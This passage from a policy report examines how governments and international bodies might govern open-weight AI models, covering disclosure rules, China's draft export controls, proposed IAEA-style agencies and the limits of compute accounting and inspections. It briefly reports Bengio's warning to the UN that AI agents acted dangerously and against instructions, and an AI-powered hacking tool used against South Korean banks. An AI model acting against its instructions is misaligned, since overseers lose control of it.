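The disclosure plan is meant to discourage companies from using Chinese models by embarrassing those that do, without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It may have some effect on well-known brands. Airbnb responded to the report by stressing that it relies overwhelmingly on American models. But the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, so many customers evidently accept their origin. Companies also may not know which models are inside the products they buy, in which case they couldn't disclose them.

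The House committees' recommendations are similarly cautious. The committees want the country to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit distillation and set lasting rules with allies. They compare the situation with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison works for dependence on a supplier but not for misuse, because criminals will not take part in a replacement programme.

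The committees cite South Korea, where attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American disclosure rule would not have affected such an attack.

Tech Policy Press argues instead that the US government should not ban any open-weight models but should require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, the same standard as for closed models. This approach would treat American and Chinese models alike, and it fits the evidence better than a rule based on nationality. The government would still need a way to make foreign developers comply, and the summer's dispute suggests that it lacks one.

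### China's rules on release

China has regulated AI services more closely than the publication of weights. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to register public chatbots and assess their security. The rules apply to services offered to people in mainland China, so a developer that only puts weights online for foreigners largely falls outside them. Webster notes that the rules commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally.

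In July 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with developers about stricter rules. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

The Chinese commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft revision of China's export catalogue on 16 October together with the science ministry. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, need a licence for restricted ones and can export the rest freely. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, as well as biotechnology and solar power. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most capable AI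 systems as the main target.

The draft's rules for a model depend on how it leaves China. The ministry explained the differences in a question-and-answer statement published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
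| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence, which is automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, usually granted as soon as the company applies |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Exports prohibited technology | Forbidden |

The draft is thus lenient towards open release, but a developer must still get an automatic licence, which requires telling the government what it is about to publish. The Chinese government could later make approval slower or conditional without creating a new system. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement for publishing weights.

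The prohibited group, which matters more for safety, includes AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would only be restricted. A general model good enough at programming can do both. Officials could forbid a release like GLM-5.3 if they judged models by what they can do, but most open-weight models would be allowed if officials considered only tools built for the purpose. The draft also proposes to prohibit exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, which the ministry justifies on biosecurity grounds. It is uncertain whether a language model's knowledge of virology could count as such technology.

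One part took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let its owner come under foreign control. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. After DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that AI companies could carry on their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

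Registration gives the Chinese government a record of who is sending what abroad. Exporters report the recipient, the country and the intended use, which makes sense for a contract with one foreign company. A developer that publishes weights for everyone cannot provide useful information on any of these.

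## What would an international AI agency do?

National rules bind only the developers a government can punish, so many people want an international body as well. They often call it "an IAEA for AI", but use the phrase for organisations with very different powers. Some would only compare test results and share information, while one would enforce a treaty under which states could destroy an illegal data centre.

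### The jobs an agency could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper in the debate, lists eight functions that international bodies could perform and groups them into four possible organisations. The group behind it included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper assigns setting standards and inspecting to one organisation, but the table here separates them because later proposals differ most on inspection.

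| Job | What the body would do | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | There is little research to assess, and governments may politicise it |
| Setting standards | Write safety rules and help countries apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering | Rules take a long time to agree, and AI changes quickly |
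| Inspecting | Check whether countries keep to the rules | IAEA | States fear hidden cheating by others and the loss of their own secrets |
| Sharing benefits | Buy or build AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous abilities may spread along with useful ones |
| Joint research | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN (particle physics); ITER (nuclear fusion) | Companies may refuse access, and the project may draw researchers away from them |

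The IAEA appears twice because it both carries out inspections and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel. It also publishes safety standards, so someone who asks for "an IAEA" for AI could mean an agency that does any of these three jobs.

Inspection can be mild or severe. Ho and colleagues put self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, at the mild end. FATF and ICAO go further and check whether countries have adopted the right regulations. The severe end would be finding and inspecting large data centres, which is closest to nuclear safeguards. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

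States also need a reason to join. In aviation, countries can close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could similarly refuse AI imports from uncertified countries. They also suggest offering members access to a shared AI system or to computing power. Open-weight models weaken both incentives. Users can download a model without border officials noticing, so an import ban is harder to enforce than an airspace closure. A country that can already download Kimi K3 also has less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for a shared model, unless the shared model is much better.

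### OpenAI's three versions

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could:

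- inspect systems and require audits;
- test whether developers met safety standards;
- limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to guard it.

Tracking computing power and energy use would help the agency find the projects. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The agency would concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. The three also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, in an agreement backed by the agency.

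They gave no figure for the threshold and did not say which states would be members. They were clearer about weaker open models. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. An authority that could limit deployment and dictate security could presumably forbid a developer to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, though the post does not say so.

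Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he wanted a new organisation to coordinate risk assessment and transparency for powerful systems. He named biosecurity among the problems that need a collective effort, and warned that centralising the technology in one company or country could be disastrous. A body that coordinates assessments is much weaker than one that can restrict deployment, and is more consistent with his warning about centralised power.

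OpenAI put forward a third version in May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global policy, proposed an international network linking CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, with other countries' safety institutes. DigitalToday reported that he cited the IAEA as an example of a higher-level body that connects national regulators. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the United States would lead the body and China would be a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments.

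Lehane also wanted the US government to require testing before developers deploy the most powerful models. National governments would therefore keep the binding power under this plan. That makes the network fairly easy to start, since several countries already have a testing institute. But if Moonshot wanted to publish a dangerous model, only the Chinese government could stop it, and the network could do no more than report its test results to that government.

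OpenAI's public proposals have moved from an international authority with its own powers to a group of national authorities. The company may have decided that governments will accept nothing stronger. It also had much more to lose from a strong regulator in 2026 than in 2023.

### Licences and inspections of industry

On 23 September 2026, executives from three leading AI companies, including Altman, briefed the UN Security Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio also addressed the Council, saying that AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions in recent months, and that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for frontier AI to be licensed like nuclear power, according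 to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026).

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must convince a regulator that a model is safe before going ahead, as a company must before running a nuclear reactor. Under most of today's AI laws, a developer may go ahead unless an authority finds a reason to intervene. Requiring approval first matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can take back the weights once they are released.

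An international body that licensed AI models would have a power the IAEA lacks. National regulators license nuclear reactors, and the IAEA cannot refuse permission for one. In a more familiar arrangement, an international agency would write the standards and national offices would issue the licences. This would again raise the question of what happens when one office is lenient.

A week before the Council met, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and former UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018. The OPCW may in one way be a better model for AI than the IAEA, because its inspectors regularly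 visit commercial chemical plants, whose owners make ordinary products and have trade secrets to protect. AI developers are mostly in the same position.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and limiting the misuse of weaker models is at most a side benefit.

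The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. What a developer could do would depend mainly on training compute:

| Training | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice | |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, with the training code; the agency can monitor it, demand copies of the model and order a pause | |
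| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two thirds of the agency's council approve an exemption, for instance for medical technology | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴; gpt-oss-120b, about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exemptions | |

The comparisons come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MIRI staff that develops the same plan. Both models were already free to download in 2025. The proposed limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the proposed limit 38 times over, by the estimate used for the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high would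 be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

Enforcing limits on compute requires control of chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the agency. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to such facilities. The agency would then continuously monitor how operators used the clusters, and operators would have to switch off any whose use it could not determine. It would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

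The treaty would also restrict research, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. This is the part most likely to offend scientists, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. They include it because the compute needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what would have taken 27 times as much at the start. Without limits on research, the agency would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers.

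#### Who would decide, and who would act

The agency would have a conference in which every member state had one vote, an executive council of 15, and a technical staff under a director-general. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the executive council, but no veto. If a government was suspected of hiding a project, eight votes would be enough to order a "challenge inspection", and the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The OPCW, whose structure the draft resembles, makes such inspections easier to start, because an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

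Scher and colleagues propose a different council, which would at first include only the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, and probably neither would join a council where it could be outvoted. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. Other states would therefore have to join. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding the limits in stages.

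Enforcement would go far beyond what the IAEA can do. The council could call for sanctions or require a country to give up hardware. As a last resort, member states could take "protective actions" against members and non-members, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The states would carry out these actions themselves, and the council would review each one. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

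Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their plan does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and some risk that governments would abuse the monitoring. Whether the plan is worth these drawbacks depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. For a reader worried mainly about bioterrorism, the treaty would impose a great deal of control without directly addressing the problem.

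#### What the treaty would mean for open weights

The draft has no rule on publishing weights, though its ban on publishing forbidden research might cover some of the technical reports that developers release with their models. It would affect open-weight models indirectly, because nobody could legally train a successor to today's leading ones. The supply of stronger open-weight models would stop, but people could keep the models they had already downloaded.

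They could also run many of them. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that most users would have to run it in a declared facility, but Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, which the treaty would not regulate.

Altering a published model would be just as easy. Fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion parameters in use at a time, on the 305 million tokens of the *Deep Ignorance* tests would take about:

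6 × 42 billion × 305 million ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 1/130 of the level at which anyone would have to notify the agency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures. Their plan assumes that the world stops before reaching that point.

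### The United Nations and the candidates to lead it

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an agency similar to the IAEA in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). His recent requests are less specific. On 24 November 2026, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and progress towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Either an agency or a panel of auditors could provide that oversight.

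The largest obstacle is the United States. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight the same day. Trump's statement seems to rule out a UN agency with power over American companies. It may not rule out a network led by the United States, which could be one attraction of OpenAI's plan.

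Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. Four candidates to succeed him as UN secretary-general took part in the first public dialogues in April, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), and by September there were eight. One of them, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for nuclear-style regulation of AI in an interview published on 16 September (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In a fuller version of the interview (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026), she said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future and should cooperate rather than compete. She also mentioned her friendship with Trump, which might help her.

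Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, for UN Secretary-General in November 2025. In July 2026 he told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone claim to govern it all together. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading AI companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

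RIA Novosti's headline for the interview said that Grossi opposed global control of AI. That fairly summarizes his first remark but leaves out his second, about common criteria and minimum guarantees. These are a form of standard-setting, and somebody would have to check that the guarantees were met.

A-Baki wants AI regulated as strictly as nuclear weapons, while Grossi doubts that anyone can govern the whole field. They are closer on the first practical step, because an agreement between the United States and China on a few minimum guarantees would give each of them part of what they asked for. Such an agreement would be more like an arms control treaty between two rivals than like the IAEA, whose inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons.

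Grossi's scepticism matters because he runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for proposed AI agencies. His argument is stronger against an agency that tries to oversee all AI than against one limited to frontier training, which few companies can afford.

### Does "Pacing the Frontier" ask for an agency?

The staff petition of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks only for an "international effort" to develop tools, not for an international body. Its full text names no organisation, members or powers, and does not mention open weights (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). It also does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

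Some of what the signatories want would still require someone outside the companies to check compliance. The petition says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company would therefore want proof that its rivals had slowed down too, and experts told Nolan that developers were looking for neutral, government-backed guidance that could provide it. An agency could provide that proof, but so could two governments checking each other. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools with other developers and "the open-source community". That mention is one of the few signs that anyone involved had considered developers who publish their weights.

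### The proposals compared

In the table, "silent" means that a published text does not address the point, and "none reported" means that a proposal is known from press accounts that do not mention the point.

| Proposal | Membership | Power to inspect | Power to forbid | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Silent | Yes, above a threshold of capability or resources | Yes, through limits on deployment | Open-source projects exempt below the threshold; silent on publication above it |
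| Altman, February 2026 | None reported | None reported; the body would coordinate risk assessment | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's network, May 2026 | Led by the United States, with China as a member | None reported; national institutes would test models | None reported; governments would decide | None reported |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Open to all states; council of 15 | Yes, including challenge inspections | Yes, for training, chips and research | Silent on publication; bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
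| A-Baki, September 2026 | Agreement between the United States and China | None reported | Regulation like that of nuclear weapons; no specific power reported | None reported |
| Grossi, July 2026 | None reported; would involve leading companies | None reported; wants minimum guarantees | None reported | None reported |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Silent; asks for US support | Silent | Silent; wants tools for pacing development | Silent |

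## Could inspectors detect and stop a violation?

If countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models, inspectors could probably detect a large unauthorised training run in a data centre they were free to enter. A secret data centre would be much harder to find, and copies of a finished model would be almost impossible to find. Stopping a violation would depend on governments, because the IAEA, the usual template for such inspectors, can report a country but cannot punish it.

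### How nuclear safeguards work

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had nuclear safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. States without nuclear weapons normally sign a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including any they have failed to declare. The five recognised nuclear powers accept much narrower agreements. Each gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect.

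A state has 30 days from the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect to report all its nuclear material to the IAEA, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. It also hands over the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the design with the building, according to the American non-profit NTI. After that, the state reports any nuclear material that enters or leaves each accounting zone.

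Material accounting then works much like stocktaking in a shop:

missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 107 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 110 kg, so 3 kg is missing. In a store of sealed containers, any difference calls for an investigation, but in a plant that handles powders and liquids, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact.

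To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture and are not the minimum a bomb needs. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

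Accounting alone cannot ensure that no plutonium is missing from a large plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel balances its accounts. For a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, enough for a bomb and what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". If someone took that much, the shortfall might look like ordinary measurement error.

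Seals, cameras and radiation detectors help close this gap. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Some detectors run without an inspector present and send their data directly to the agency. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to a 2022 IAEA bulletin.

Inspectors also visit sites to examine records, take their own measurements of the material and check the instruments. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but some visits are unannounced. How often they go depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In 2022 a core group of about 275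 inspectors covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or nearly five each.

During a visit, inspectors may wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloth. Laboratories can then analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and learn, for example, how far someone has enriched uranium. Such environmental sampling can reveal undeclared work that ended long ago.

At first, the IAEA focused on facilities that states had declared. After it discovered undeclared material and activities in several countries, it drew up the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already visiting a site, the notice for other buildings there can be two hours or less. The state can ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets as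 long as inspectors can still do their work. The agency can use these powers to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

If a state does not resolve a serious problem, the IAEA's director-general brings it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority of the members voting, under the Statute reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA operates with the consent of participating states and cannot enforce anything alone, and predicts that an AI agency would face similar limits.

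### Which nuclear tools would work for AI?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. For each, Krawec looked for an equivalent in model development or computing, and asked how hard it would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. She discusses three in detail.

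- **A database of public information (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. An AI version could gather model releases, research papers, patents and shipping records for chips. Researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.
- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. They could add incidents, outside audits and the results of attacks on their own models, but only if they chose to.
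- **An inventory of hardware (low).** A nuclear plant must list every batch of material it holds. A data centre could confidentially list its chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers this sound in principle, but no international body exists that could demand such a list.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would help outsiders notice that a company was building a huge data centre, but a developer that meant to break an agreement would keep its plans off the internet and out of its voluntary reports. The hardware inventory would be the most useful of the three tools against such a developer, and the obstacle to it is political rather than technical. Her advice to compare several independent streams of information, as the IAEA does, is also good, because a cheating developer would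 then have to make its false records consistent.

The table sets the main steps of nuclear safeguards beside their nearest equivalents for a limit on training.

| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and facilities | Declare chips, data centres and large training runs | Nobody can yet require it |
| Account for material | Compare the chips' total working time with the declared work | The same chips train models and serve customers |
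| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident equipment and records of chip use | The owner controls the building and has strong reasons to interfere |
| Inspection | Count chips and check samples of the work | Inspectors might see valuable weights and code |
| Environmental sampling | Look for heat and heavy power use | Heat does not show what the chips are computing |
| Additional Protocol | Visit suspected data centres | The state has to agree |

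### Accounting for computing power

Chips and data centres are the nearest match to nuclear material. Advanced chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. A large training run also needs many chips for a long time. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and uses 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic working rate for an Nvidia H100:

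10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A run that takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips would take about 290 days on 1,000. Both use about 290,000 chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for a day. An agency could treat that number as its significant quantity. The 29 days would correspond to the nuclear conversion time, and inspectors who came once a year would miss the whole run.

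At a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 3 million chip-days every 30 days. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use nearly 10% of them, which even fairly rough records should reveal. But MIRI's draft treaty bans most training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would use only about 1%, the same share as the expected measurement error in a plutonium plant, and broken or idle chips could easily explain the missing chip-days. Compute accounting therefore suits a high threshold much better than a low one.

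Counting chips does not show what they were used for. An operator could claim that a tenth of its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a forbidden model. To check, inspectors could take saved copies of a declared model from two points in its training and rerun a sample of the steps between them. If the declared work did not account for all the chips' time, the operator would have to explain the rest. These checks would bring inspectors close to the developer's most valuable secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several security agreements, predicts that AI inspections will need access to data centres and code, and treats the balance between openness and secrecy as a central difficulty. Managed access eases that problem in nuclear plants, where an operator can hang a sheet over a machine, but it is less clear how inspectors could check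 a computation without seeing it.

The inventory also has to be complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations, since a declaration can be correct about every data centre it lists and still leave one out. The paper judges each verification method partly by how likely it is to catch a determined major government quickly. A company's hardware may also be outside its own country, as in the American accusation that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand. Chipmakers' records would help, because inspectors could compare the number of chips sold with the number declared. But an agency could not itself cut off the supply of chips. *The open weight paradox* notes that even in the nuclear field, export controls belong to states and groups of supplier states, not to the IAEA.

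### Why a finished model escapes the accounts

None of this helps much once training is over. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, the weights fill:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

That is close to the actual download size of 1.56 terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours.

An inventory can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but not that someone has copied a model, because the original stays in place. The copies also give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. Inspectors who want to control a model through its hardware therefore have to act during the training run, or at least before the weights leave the developer's servers. After that, they could still look for the large groups of chips that run the biggest models, but not for the many smaller machines that can run the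 rest.

### Is AI too intangible to inspect?

In June 2023, soon after OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British institute Chatham House. They argued that nuclear weapons require special materials, tiny traces of which can expose secret work. AI, they wrote, is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses and is hard or impossible to contain, especially when developers publish it. They preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with national product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

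Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a comprehensive ban on AI would be practically impossible to verify, because advanced work may be secret and the technology spreads quickly into many systems.

The usual reply is that large-scale training is tangible because it takes buildings, power lines and thousands of scarce chips. Afina and Lewis accept that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's layers of inspections, cameras, sampling, satellite images and accounting a vital role model for monitoring compute. The reply works for frontier training runs, but not for the published models that worried Afina and Lewis, which are as intangible as they said.

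The objection that AI is general-purpose is harder to answer. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but uranium's enrichment level is a good clue to its purpose. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while Afina and Lewis put weapons-grade uranium above 90%. Inspectors have no comparable measure for a training run. From outside, training a medical assistant looks like training a model that can design a pathogen, so a limit on compute would stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that need little compute. Specialised biological models, for example, can be tiny compared with frontier models.

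An agency could test the models instead, but it would need highly skilled inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who run the plant, whereas testing what a model can do requires comparable ability. For example, OpenAI had to retrain gpt-oss with expert data before it could estimate what a skilled attacker might get out of it. Less skilled inspectors would tend to underestimate the danger. An agency could hire good testers or borrow them from national institutes, but experts could dispute their judgement more easily than they could dispute the measured weight of nuclear material.

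### Secret sites and falling compute needs

A large secret data centre would be easier to spot than a small one. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. A site that size needs a strong grid connection or its own power plant, and it gives off heat all day. Satellites might detect these signs, though Krawec lists thermal and radar images of data centres as a subject for further research. Ordinary cloud computing produces the same heat, so satellite images could at best help inspectors decide where to ask for a visit.

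Better training methods make the problem worse every year. If they keep cutting compute needs threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a secret project could shrink quickly even with the same type of chip:

| Years from now | Training compute for the same ability | Chips for a 29-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
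| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 370 | 0.5 MW |

A site drawing half a megawatt uses as much power as a few large supermarkets, and no satellite would pick it out. Small clusters would gain as well. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unregulated need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Three years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months.

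Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem. The significant quantities for uranium in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, are still in use because the physics has not changed. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more sites, or restrict research into better methods, as MIRI proposes. Otherwise, the limit would gradually stop covering the abilities it was set to control. It would still delay their spread, but the agency's founders should not expect it to last for decades.

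### What happened when states broke the nuclear rules

Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They add that the agency's discoveries helped to reverse violations, except in North Korea. Events in Iran since then suggest their judgement was too generous.

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the facilities it had declared. They learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then forced Iraq to accept far more intrusive inspections, and inspectors dismantled the programme. This worked because defeat had left Iraq with little choice.

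Inspectors detected North Korea's violation early, but that did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 they found that its first declaration of how much plutonium it had separated did not match their own evidence. The Board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended that decision during negotiations, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009. Other countries now have to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech.

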